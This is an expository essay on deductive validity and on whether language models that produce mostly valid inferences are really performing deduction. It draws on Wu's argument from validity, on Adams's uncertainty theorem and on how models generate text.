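# Why a high rate of valid inferences does not guarantee deductive reliability in language models

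## Validity, proof and how a language model produces an argument

In deductive reasoning, of which mathematical proof is the standard example, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write deductive arguments, many of them correct. In *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, the philosopher Yiling Wu (2026) argues that being correct often, or even nearly always, is not enough to count as deduction, and that enlarging a statistically trained model will not provide this guarantee unless the way the model represents things also changes. Whether Wu is right depends on what makes an argument valid and on what a language model does when it writes one.

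### Valid and invalid arguments

One of Wu's examples is a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises:

> All mammals are warm-blooded.
> Whales are mammals.
> Therefore, whales are warm-blooded.

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every possible situation in which its premises are true. For example, the premises "All mammals are warm-blooded" and "All whales are mammals" validly imply "All whales are warm-blooded." If the premises were true and the conclusion false, there would have to be a whale that is not warm-blooded. But that whale would be a mammal by the second premise, and therefore warm-blooded by the first, so no such situation is possible.

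Now take an argument that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, says a large majority of college students accept as valid:

> All roses are flowers.
> Some flowers fade quickly.
> Therefore, some roses fade quickly.

It is invalid to argue that some roses fade quickly because all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly. In a world where poppies drop their petals within a day and every rose lasts for months, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Such a situation is called a counterexample, and a single one makes an argument invalid, however unlikely the situation is. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which used the roses argument to test language models, explains that the premises don't require any roses to be among the flowers that fade quickly.

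A second way to give a counterexample, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains, is to keep the pattern of the argument and change the subject until the failure is obvious. An example is "All whales are mammals; some mammals lay eggs; therefore some whales lay eggs." Both premises are true, since the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, but the conclusion is false because no whale does.

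The roses argument is surely tempting partly because its conclusion is true, since plenty of real roses fade quickly. But validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion, and it rules out only the combination of true premises and a false conclusion. An invalid argument can still reach a true conclusion by luck, and a valid one can reach a false conclusion from false premises. A logic handout from the University of Colorado gives this example: all hippos can fly, everything that can fly has been to the moon, and therefore all hippos have been to the moon. Every line is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

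Much good reasoning does not aim at this standard. Someone who has seen only white swans and expects the next one to be white makes an ampliative inference, one whose conclusion goes beyond what the premises guarantee.

### Form, rules and proofs

A reader can tell that the whale argument is valid without knowing any zoology. Replacing its nouns with letters gives "all B are C; all A are B; therefore all A are C", which is valid whatever A, B and C stand for. The hippo argument has the same form with its premises in the other order. The order of the premises doesn't affect validity, but the order of the words within each sentence can. Wu points out that "all dogs are mammals" and "all mammals are dogs" contain the same parts but support entirely different inferences.

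Logicians require validity to depend on form, and the step from "this is water" to "this is H₂O" shows why. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything else, in which case there is no possible situation where the premise is true and the conclusion false. But it took experiments to discover that water is H₂O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this is far from what anyone means by deductive validity. In a 1936 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, the logician Alfred Tarski stated both requirements, that true premises never go with a false conclusion and that the form of the sentences determines whether the conclusion follows. Modern logic meets both requirements by letting the meaning of every word vary from one situation to another, except for logical words such as "all", "some", "not" and "if". If "water"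 can mean anything, the step to H₂O has easy counterexamples, while the whale argument still has none.

A rule of inference is a pattern that lets a reasoner write down a new line based on earlier ones. The best known is modus ponens, which lets us infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". For example, from "if the university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol" and "the university charges high fees", we can infer "only the rich will enrol". The rule is safe because "if P then Q" is false whenever P is true and Q is false, so if the conditional and P are both true, Q must be true.

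The pattern "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" looks much like modus ponens but is invalid. If high fees would mean that only the rich enrol at a university, the fact that only the rich enrol still does not prove that it charges high fees. It might charge nothing and have an entrance exam that rewards expensive tutoring. Even modus ponens works only if P means the same thing both times, as Wu stresses. The whale argument would fail if "mammals" meant one group of animals in the first premise and a slightly different group in the second.

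A proof strings such steps together. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, defines it as a sequence of steps, each of which applies a rule of inference to the premises or to earlier results, with the conclusion as the last line. Every rule has to be "sound", meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. (Of a whole argument, logicians use "sound" differently, to mean valid with true premises.) Why a proof of this kind is valid at any length takes two lines to show:

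1. Take any situation in which all the premises are true. Every step draws a true line from true lines, so the first new line is true, then the second, and so on to the last.
2. That could have been any situation at all in which the premises are true, so the conclusion is true in every one of them, and the whole argument is valid.

A proof with ten million lines is as reliable as one with ten, provided that every step is valid. Some philosophers resist chaining arguments together when the words are vague, but the practice is accepted in standard logic and in mathematics. One invalid step removes the assurance for everything that depends on it, even if the last line happens to be true. Because the steps are small and the rules explicit, programs called proof checkers can inspect them one at a time.

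### How a language model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model, in the technical sense, as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probabilities are computed by a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion of them. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

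That yields one set of probabilities for one position. To get a whole answer, the software around the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Each token in a chatbot's answer to "Is the roses argument valid?" therefore depends on the question and on all the tokens before it in the answer.

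How should the software pick? The simplest policy is always to take the likeliest token, known as greedy decoding. It involves no chance, so the same text always leads to the same continuation, but Jurafsky and Martin report that the results tend to be generic and repetitive. The usual policy is sampling, which amounts to rolling a die weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the die. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the formula, so a low temperature favours the front-runner and a high one evens things out. Their example continues the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words:

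| Next word | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

Random sampling can cause logical errors, but removing it makes a model's verdicts consistent, not necessarily correct. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to "valid" and 0.1 to "invalid" for the whale argument, which is valid. Sampling at temperature 1 produces the wrong verdict one time in ten, and greedy decoding never does. If the same model assigns 0.6 to "valid" for the roses argument, which is invalid, greedy decoding produces the wrong verdict every time.

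### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. If that token was "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the penalty is about 0.82; at 0.08, it would be about 2.5. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

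The training target rewards a model for predicting what people write, regardless of validity, and people write both proofs and fallacies. If most writers who begin the roses argument finish it in the usual way, then the usual ending is a good prediction. Still, much text is hard to predict without some understanding of its subject. A system that can work out what follows can more easily predict the next line of a correct proof, so training puts some pressure on a model to learn logic, in proportion to how much logic improves its predictions.

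Later stages of training have different targets. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked one as better, and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this last stage, the model writes attempts, a program judges them right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Jurafsky and Martin give a school problem of the sort developers use, which asks how much seed Herman needs for December, January and February if he feeds the birds half a cup every morning and afternoon. The answer is 90 cups, which a computer can confirm without human help. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes a massive step in performance from the end of 2024 onwards to models trained with large amounts of this kind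 of reinforcement learning and to the use of more computation on each answer.

This comes much closer to rewarding sound reasoning than prediction does, though how close depends on what the program checks. If it checks only the final number, an attempt that reaches 90 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

The attempts are usually long because these models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. It began as a prompting method in which the user gave the model worked examples that included the reasoning, and developers now train models to do it by default. It helps because of the loop described above. Once the model has written "31 + 31 + 28 = 90 days", that line is part of the input for the next one, so the model can build on the result instead of doing everything at once.

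A chain of thought can look just like a proof, in which a rule licenses each new line. But a line in a chain of thought appears because its tokens were probable enough for the software to pick them. The generation loop has no separate stage that checks whether the line follows from earlier ones, so any checking has to happen inside the network's computation or in further text that the model writes about its earlier text.

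### What "statistical" can mean

A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Prompting does not change them, and anything the model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A trained model is therefore a fixed function that always produces the same probabilities for the same text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, in practice, commercial models give varying answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. It attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which alter how many requests a machine processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes this variation but runs about 34% slower on average. The software also lets the user fix the seed, the number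 that starts the random number generator, so that even sampled answers are the same on every run.

Calling a language model "statistical" can mean that developers arrived at its weights by lowering an average penalty over a sample of text, or that the software draws its output at random. It can also describe the function the model computes, for instance if its classification of an argument as valid or invalid depends on how familiar the combination of words is and not on the argument's form. People easily confuse these meanings, but none of them implies the others.

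A single artificial neuron can compute the logical "and" by adding two inputs, each 0 or 1, and firing if the total exceeds 1.5. It fires exactly when both inputs are 1, as anyone can confirm by checking the four possible input pairs. What it computes does not depend on whether an engineer chose the 1.5 or a training procedure produced it from a few thousand random examples.

Output can also be random and still always be valid. A program could write proofs by choosing at random, at each step, among the sound rules that apply. Its proofs would differ from run to run and many would be pointless, but none would be invalid.

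A program can be statistical in the way that should worry a logician even if nobody trained it and it uses no randomness. For example, a program might look up how often the words of an argument's conclusion occur together in a library of texts, and accept the argument if the count is high. It might well accept the whale argument, and it might accept the roses argument for the same reason. It would give the same bad verdict every time.

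Wu's claim about scaling depends on this last sense of the word. The paper allows that any process, including reinforcement learning, could give a system the structure that deduction requires, and it treats whether a given model has acquired that structure as an empirical question. Answering that question requires evidence about the function the model computes. It can't be answered from how developers trained the model or how its software picks tokens.

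## How deductive and ampliative reasoning are judged

A birdwatcher who has seen a thousand swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white has reasoned fairly well but is wrong, because Australia has black swans. A valid deductive argument cannot fail this way. If an argument presented as deductive leads from true premises to a false conclusion even once, it is invalid. So an error rate that is respectable for a reasoner who claims only that the conclusions are probable can be a sign of faulty logic in one who claims that they must follow from the premises.

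### Ampliative inference and new evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives an example of an argument with a thousand premises, each reporting one white swan. Together the premises make the conclusion highly likely but don't guarantee it. Arkoudas gives the conventional definition of an ampliative argument as one whose premises can be true while its conclusion is false. On the same conventional view, the conclusion of a deductive argument contains only information that was already in the premises, even if only latently.

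Taken literally, this definition also covers the roses argument. Whether that argument is a blunder depends on what its author claims. A student who presents it as a proof has made a mistake, but a gardener who concludes only that roses might fade quickly, because they are flowers and some flowers do, has made a weak but harmless guess.

Philosophers usually divide ampliative inference into induction, which generalises from cases, and abduction, which infers an explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who finds footprints by the window and a laptop missing, and infers a burglary. Then a friend messages to apologise for borrowing the laptop. Both premises are still true, but burglary is no longer a reasonable conclusion.

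Adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. The new premise can only rule out some of the situations in which the original premises are true, and the conclusion is true in all those that remain.

New evidence can still count against a premise. The naked mole-rat is a mammal that controls its body temperature so poorly that some biologists call it cold-blooded, which counts against the premise that all mammals are warm-blooded. Anyone who gives up that premise needs another reason to think that whales are warm-blooded, but the whale argument is still valid.

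### What "correct 95% of the time" means

Suppose someone has to predict the colour of a ball drawn at random from an urn holding 95 white balls and 5 black ones. The best policy is to always predict white, which is right 95% of the time. Drawing a black ball does not mean the reasoning was mistaken, since nobody with the same information could do better.

Suppose a student hands in 100 proofs, of which 95 are valid. Each of the other five contains a step that does not follow, which a careful reader could find from the page alone. These errors were not due to any fact about the world, and the student could have had a perfect record by handing in only the 95 valid proofs. Wu calls a 95% success rate excellent for induction, but bases the argument from validity on the claim that the same rate means something quite different for deduction.

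According to Wu, the two standards also make different demands on a reasoner's concepts. Someone can generalise about swans with only a rough idea of where swans end and geese begin, because the conclusion is only probable. But even a slight shift in the meaning of a term, such as "mammals" in the whale argument, can make a deduction invalid. Wu ranks five types of reasoning by how precise they require concepts to be: induction, analogy, causal reasoning, deduction and formal logic. The main boundary is between causal reasoning, whose conclusions need only be well supported, and deduction, whose conclusions must follow necessarily. Wu concedes that some reasoning, such as complex reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different, may straddle this boundary.

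The meaning of the 95% also depends on whether it counts true conclusions or valid inferences. A marker who counts true conclusions gives the invalid roses argument full marks, because some roses do fade quickly, and fails a student who reasons flawlessly from a textbook full of errors. The rate of true conclusions therefore reflects both the quality of the premises and the quality of the steps.

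### Uncertain premises and unreliable steps

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a story about a student named John to ask what a valid argument is worth if its premises are uncertain. A notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John learns from Bright that Bright is not lecturing today, infers that Dullard is, and goes to the pub. There a fellow student, Mary, asks how he can be sure of his premises, and John admits that the notice may be wrong and that Bright may have lied.

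The answer is a theorem associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits its first proof to Suppes in 1966, and Edgington credits Adams with first recognising its importance. Define the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability. Then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

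The proof is short:

1. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. So the probability that the conclusion is false is no higher than the probability that at least one premise is.
2. The probability that at least one premise is false is no higher than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. It equals the sum if no two premises can be false together, and is lower if they sometimes are.

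If John is 99% sure of each of his two premises, he should be at least 98% sure that Dullard is lecturing. With ten premises, each 99% certain, he should be at least 90% sure of the conclusion, because its uncertainty can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If all ten premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

An invalid argument provides no such floor. Edgington imagines a tennis competition in which everyone plays everyone. Someone can consistently give Mary a 90% chance of beating John, John an 80% chance of beating Sue, and Mary no chance of beating Sue, because Sue's style of play might suit Mary badly. If the first two probabilities are instead about who scores higher on a test, Mary's chance of outscoring Sue must be at least 70%, because if Mary outscores John and John outscores Sue, Mary must outscore Sue.

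All of this assumes that the steps are valid. If a reasoner instead has only true premises but makes ten independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all ten are valid is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. That is almost the same figure as before, but the risk now comes from invalid steps rather than false premises.

| | Ten premises, each 99% certain; every step valid | Premises true; ten independent steps, each 99% reliable |
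|---|---|---|
| Chance that nothing has gone wrong | at least 90% | about 90% |
| After someone confirms the premises | 100% | about 90% |
| After someone confirms the steps | at least 90% | 100% |
| Effect of a longer proof from the same premises | none | a lower chance |

The last row matters most for mathematics, where a few axioms can support thousands of lines of proof. If a reasoner's steps are unreliable, each extra line makes an error more likely, even if the axioms are certain.

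A language model usually supplies premises as well as inference steps, since it fills in facts and theorems that the user never mentioned. A wrong final answer doesn't show whether a premise or a step was wrong. A better source of facts would fix the error if the model misremembered a theorem and then applied it correctly, but not if it applied a correct theorem to a case the theorem doesn't cover.

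### When small uncertainties add up

Mary has a good reply to John, the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is almost certain to lose. But the million premises "Ticket 1 will lose", "Ticket 2 will lose" and so on validly imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. Each premise has an uncertainty of one in a million, so the uncertainties add up to 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero.

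Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that a valid argument can have very probable premises and an improbable conclusion if it needs all of its premises. With a hundred premises that are each 99% certain, the conclusion's probability could be as low as zero. The conclusion is safer when the premises are redundant, meaning that it does not depend on every one of them. In their example, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people about their party, and 629 say that they are Democrats. It follows deductively from the 1,000 reports that exactly 629 are Democrats, but this conclusion is unreliable because one wrong report could make it false. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it would still be true if as many as 29 of the reports were wrong.

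Suppose each report is 99% certain. "At least 600" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 Democratic reports are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a refined version of the theorem that weights each premise's uncertainty by how essential the premise is. Each report's weight here is 1/30, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.01 ÷ 30, or about 21%. "At least 600" is therefore at least 79% certain, whereas the theorem guarantees nothing for "exactly 629".

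If the errors are independent, thirty of them are far less likely than that. But Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption that needs supporting evidence, not as a part of logic. The same caution applies to assuming that the ten steps are independent. If a reasoner's errors cluster, so that some chains contain several and most contain none, then more than 90% of the chains, and as many as 99%, could be entirely valid.

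### Harman's objection

It is open to question whether a reasoner should be judged by the standards of logic. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986, as Wu reports, that ordinary reasoning is the revision of beliefs, guided by practical considerations, rather than deduction. Someone who discovers that their beliefs imply that hippos have been to the moon gives up one of those beliefs instead of accepting the conclusion. Logic shows that the beliefs and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true, but it doesn't settle which of them to drop.

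The lottery paradox and the related paradox of the preface both support Harman here. As Edgington describes the preface paradox, an author believes each statement in her book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems sensible, so it would be a bad rule that everyone must believe whatever follows from their beliefs.

Wu accepts nearly all of this and agrees that most everyday reasoning is ampliative and does not need deduction. But Wu argues that people sometimes derive conclusions that they intend to follow necessarily, and that this is a real ability with its own requirements. Wu places this position between Harman's and that of the psychologist Lance Rips, who defended deduction as central to thought.

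The reply works because an argument's validity does not depend on what people decide to believe. Someone who offers a proof claims that the conclusion follows, so it is fair to check whether it does. However, the reply limits the argument about deductive reliability to cases where someone needs the conclusion to follow, as in a mathematical proof. A chatbot that recommends a restaurant or guesses why a car won't start can't be faulted for failing to reason deductively.

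### Is the distinction fragile?

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) introduce a set of proof tasks for language models. They call the distinction between ampliative and non-ampliative inference "much more fragile than usually assumed" and argue against it from both sides.

One objection is that deduction does tell people new things. Before Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, mathematicians suspected that Fermat's last theorem was true but did not know it. The proof gave them a justification and connected the theorem to distant parts of mathematics. It would be odd to insist that they learned nothing beyond what the axioms already contained. In his earlier paper, Arkoudas notes that philosophers call this puzzle the "scandal of deduction" and have no widely accepted solution to it.

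But an inference is ampliative when its premises do not guarantee its conclusion, whether or not anyone already knew the conclusion. Nobody knew that Fermat's last theorem was true until it was proved, yet there is no possible situation in which the axioms are true and the theorem is false. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept that deduction is non-ampliative in this narrow sense, which is the only sense the argument about deductive reliability requires.

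Arkoudas and Batzoglou's other, more serious objection is that many arguments that look ampliative become deductive once someone writes down the missing premises. For example, a schoolbook answer of 138 for the area of a field does not strictly follow from the wording of the question, which omits the definition of a rectangle and the formula for its area, but nobody would call the calculation a guess. They make the same point about statistics. When an analyst fits a straight line to data and uses it to predict a new case, the prediction follows deductively from the data, the decision to use straight lines, the rule for choosing the best one, and assumptions about where the data came from. The uncertainty lies in whether the assumptions are true. They cite philosophers who extend this view to all reasoning, including Alan Musgrave, who holds that deductive logic is the only logic anyone has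 or needs, but they take no final position themselves.

Adding the premise "all swans are the same colour as the ones I have seen" also makes the swan argument valid, but that premise is false because Australia has black swans. The addition moves the risk of error from the inference to the premises, where it is included in the uncertainty that Adams's theorem sums, and the birdwatcher is no less likely to reach a false conclusion.

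A charitable reader cannot be free to add just any premise, or every argument could be made valid. Anyone can make the roses argument valid by adding the premise "if all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, then some roses fade quickly". On the reading of "if" that standard logic uses, this premise is true because some roses do fade quickly. The formula for the area of a rectangle is a fair addition because it is established independently of the answer, whereas the only support for the premise about roses is the conclusion itself. Whether an argument counts as deductive or ampliative can therefore depend on how someone writes it out, but this does not excuse a reasoner who claims that a conclusion follows from stated premises when it doesn't.

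### Learning as derivation

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (Kim and Kang, 2026) goes further and treats learning from data as a kind of proof. It starts from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which implies that a machine computes a value exactly when a formal system of arithmetic can prove that it does. The paper then adds a record of observations to the system. If it rained today, for example, the record sets today's rain variable to 1.

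By Kim and Kang's definition, a machine learns a function only if every value it returns has a "proper" derivation, which uses only axioms, definitions, recorded observations and their consequences. A derivation that also needs a sweeping assumption about the data is valid, but they call it "mere" derivation and do not count it as learning. They mainly object to the assumption that all observations are independent draws from the same distribution. Much of the standard theory of machine learning relies on this assumption, but no finite record can prove it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou accept a prediction from a fitted line as a deduction from assumptions of this sort. Kim and Kang agree that such derivations are valid but deny that the machine has thereby learned the true probability.

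They also argue that the assumption is circular when the aim is to learn a true probability, such as tomorrow's chance of rain. Measuring a machine's error requires knowing when its forecast differs from the true probability, but we observe only whether it rains, and it can rain whether the true probability was 0.3 or 0.9. The assumption gets around this by stipulating that the samples share a single probability, which is already a claim about the true probability. "Circular" seems too strong for simple cases, since we can assume that a coin has some fixed bias without assuming what the bias is.

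Even if the proposal succeeds, it does not guarantee that ampliative conclusions are true. Kim and Kang show that a machine can meet their conditions in only one case, the probability of a sentence within a finite collection of everything people have said or written up to some date. An ideal machine with the whole collection could calculate that probability exactly. They leave sentences that nobody has used before as an open problem, and a new proof is likely to contain many of those.

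Kim and Kang also stress that the machine's conclusions about the world remain probabilistic, even though it derives them deductively. If a machine proved that a line has a 95% probability of coming next in a text, the proof would not show whether that line follows logically from the lines before it.

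## The argument from validity, premise by premise

If 95% of a machine's inferences are valid, it seems natural to say that it performs deduction and makes mistakes 5% of the time. Wu disagrees. On Wu's account, the machine performs only "a probabilistic simulation" of deduction, because nothing in the way it works assures anyone that a particular inference is valid. Wu gives this argument from validity in a few paragraphs of prose. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

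1. An inference is either valid or invalid, with nothing in between.
2. Deduction preserves truth because of how the process works.
3. A system that matches valid inference at some rate has only a statistical relation to validity.
4. A success rate, however high, assures nothing about any given inference.
5. More parameters, data or computing power can raise the rate but leave the relation statistical.
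6. So scaling statistical learning, without structural reorganisation, cannot secure deductive reliability.

Line 6 is the insufficiency claim. "Structural reorganisation" means any change that gives the system's representations the properties that deduction needs.

Anyone citing the argument should cite the second version of *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning*, because Wu later replaced it on the preprint server arXiv with a different paper, *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, about the storage and memory access a learner needs to keep using what it has learned.

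Premise 1 applies the definition of validity. Ordinary proofs illustrate premise 2, since their validity comes from sound rules, not from a record of past successes. The hard part is saying what inside a reasoner could play the role that sound rules play in a proof.

### Four properties that deduction needs

Wu answers that the reasoner's representations must have four properties. A representation here is anything that stands for the premises inside the reasoner, such as a sentence, a picture or a pattern of activity in a network.

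| Property | What it requires | Failure it excludes | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operability | The reasoner can pick out and use the parts of a premise | Reacting to each premise as a lump that resembles something familiar | Accepting the roses argument because it looks like the whale argument |
| Consistency | Each term keeps its meaning throughout | Drift in meaning between steps | "Banks lend money; rivers have banks; so rivers have things that lend money" |
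| Structural preservation | The relations stated in the premises survive each step | Losing or changing a relation on the way | Starting with "Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy" and ending with "Cy is taller than Ann" |
| Compositionality | The arrangement of the parts affects the meaning of the whole | Confusing statements built from the same parts | Treating "only members may vote" as "members may only vote" |

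The roses argument would be valid if its first premise were "all flowers are roses" instead of "all roses are flowers", because the flowers that fade quickly would then have to be roses. A reasoner that can't tell those two sentences apart will therefore accept the fallacy even if it makes no other mistake.

Structural preservation is harder to define. If it means only that no relation gets lost, a reasoner could have all four properties and still reason badly. It could parse "if P then Q" correctly, keep the meanings of P and Q fixed, remember the conditional's direction, and still infer P from Q because it follows an invalid rule. If structural preservation instead means that every step preserves truth, it already includes soundness, and it is trivial that deduction requires it.

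Wu calls the four properties necessary but not sufficient, which fits the weaker reading. But on that reading they don't guarantee deductive reliability, which also requires the reasoner's rules to be sound.

It is also unclear whether there are four separate properties. When a statement's believability sways judgements of its validity, Wu mainly blames a lack of structural preservation in language models, but a lack of compositionality in people. Wu does say that one error can have several sources, and proposes separating them by disrupting each property in turn and seeing which kinds of reasoning suffer. Using "bank" in slightly different senses across the premises should impair deduction but leave generalising from examples fairly intact. Embedding the premises in a complicated story that makes them hard to take apart should impair deduction but leave some causal reasoning working. If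 every disruption impaired the same kinds of reasoning to the same degree, there would be little reason to count four properties.

### Mental rules and mental models

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people perform deduction. Lance Rips and other defenders of mental logic hold that people apply rules of inference to sentence-like representations. Philip Johnson-Laird argues instead that people build mental models of the possibilities the premises allow, then look for one in which the conclusion is false. Wu argues that both theories need all four properties.

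Suppose a reasoner has the premises "if the alarm is ringing, the building is empty" and "the alarm is ringing". To apply modus ponens, it has to find the "if" part of the first premise and match it with the second, which requires operability. Consistency requires both premises to be about the same alarm. Structural preservation requires the link between the alarm and the empty building to stay intact while the reasoner applies the rule, and compositionality requires the link to run from the alarm to the building, not the other way round.

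Suppose someone tests the roses argument by picturing three roses and two poppies, with only the poppies fading. They have to inspect the flowers one at a time to see that no rose is fading (operability). A rose must not turn into a poppy partway through (consistency), and all the roses must remain among the flowers while the person tries out different possibilities (structural preservation). The picture for "all roses are flowers" also has to differ from the picture for "all flowers are roses" (compositionality).

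Wu regards this agreement between rival theories as strong evidence that deduction requires the four properties, whatever the mechanism. It is some evidence, but the theories aren't fully independent, since both describe human reasoning and assume that a reasoner takes premises apart and works with the pieces.

A very different kind of reasoner might not need all four properties. Consider a program that takes a list of premises and repeats the first one as its conclusion. "P, therefore P" is valid, so the program's design guarantees that all its inferences are valid. Yet it doesn't process the internal structure of sentences, so it needs neither operability nor compositionality. The program is useless, but it shows that the four properties can be necessary only for a reasoner that handles a reasonably wide range of arguments, which is presumably what Wu has in mind. It also shows that a structural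 guarantee is worth little unless we know which inferences the reasoner can make.

Wu also draws support from the neuroscientist Vinod Goel, who reviewed 28 brain-imaging studies in 2007 and concluded that deduction does not rely on a single brain system. For example, reasoning about relations mainly engaged the right parietal cortex, while reasoning about categories engaged left frontal regions. Wu suggests that these processes share a set of requirements rather than a mechanism. The scans fit that suggestion but can't confirm it because, as Wu accepts, they don't show whether the brain's representations have the four properties.

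### How much Wu claims

Wu accepts that training could give a system the four properties, and offers no proof that statistical systems cannot reason deductively. So premise 5 means that extra size will not make up for missing properties, not that large models never acquire them.

Wu also does not require the system to use symbols. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs representations built from reusable parts, much as sentences are built from words. Wu shares their emphasis on structure but allows any medium to provide it, including the activity of a neural network. Wu's account also requires less for simple generalisation than for deduction, so it can explain why a system might do the first well and the second poorly.

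Wu acknowledges that the argument is strongest for formal logic, where every step must explicitly apply a recognised rule. It is less decisive for everyday deduction, where a reasoner's surroundings may partly make up for imperfect representations. Even a reasoner with all four properties can misread a premise. For example, someone who takes "members or students get a discount" to exclude people who are both may derive the wrong price through valid steps.

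### Valid inferences and reliable reasoners

Premise 1 is about inferences, but premise 3 is about the systems that make them. David Hume drew this distinction in the eighteenth century, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*. He wrote that in the sciences that rely on proof, "the rules are certain and infallible", but the people who apply them are not. He gave the example of merchants, who seldom rely on the certainty of arithmetic alone for long accounts, and also trust the accountant's skill and experience and the way the accounts are structured.

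Every inference is either valid or invalid, but it does not follow that a reasoner must either perform deduction perfectly or not perform it at all. Every sum is likewise either right or wrong, yet a clerk who gets 95% of sums right is still adding, and it would be odd to say that the clerk is only simulating addition.

Validity and reliability are usually defined as different properties. Validity is a relation between premises and a conclusion that holds whether or not anyone makes the inference. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, define the reliability of an inductive method as the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a tradition that likewise judges a belief by the reliability of the process that caused it.

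A process has a success rate only over some range of cases, and the same inference belongs to many ranges. The whale argument is a syllogism, an argument about animals and a short argument in English. A model might be right about 80% of syllogisms, 97% of arguments about animals and 93% of short arguments, and none of these figures is the only correct measure of how reliable its verdict on the whale argument is.

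This gives some support to premise 4, that a rate assures nothing about a given inference. But the premise is true only if "assures" means "guarantees". A high rate on similar cases is a good reason for confidence, just as a clerk's record is. It is hard to know which cases are similar enough, though, because according to *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), statistical training guarantees good results only on average and only for inputs distributed much like the training data.

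### What the argument needs

Two programs could each answer correctly 95% of the time by different means. One applies sound rules perfectly, but a faulty printer garbles one in twenty of its answers. The other has no rules of inference. It compares the wording of each argument with a library of familiar arguments and happens to be right just as often.

Both programs have the same success rate, but only the word-matching program fits Wu's description of a simulation. The program with the faulty printer performs deduction, and its errors occur afterwards. So we can't conclude from a 95% success rate alone that a system isn't performing deduction.

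On the other hand, someone who sees only the printed answers has no guarantee from either program. Wu's claim about the 95% system therefore combines two claims that need different support:

- The system's answers carry no guarantee. This follows from the error rate alone, provided that nothing marks out the wrong answers.
- The system is not performing deduction. This needs an extra premise about how the system works, namely that its correct inferences do not come from a procedure that preserves truth.

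The conclusion follows if the extra premise is added, and the 95% figure then no longer matters. The word-matching program might score 100% on a test that happened to contain only familiar arguments and still not be performing deduction. Without the extra premise, the argument shows that a high rate of valid inferences doesn't guarantee reliability, but it doesn't show that the system is only simulating deduction.

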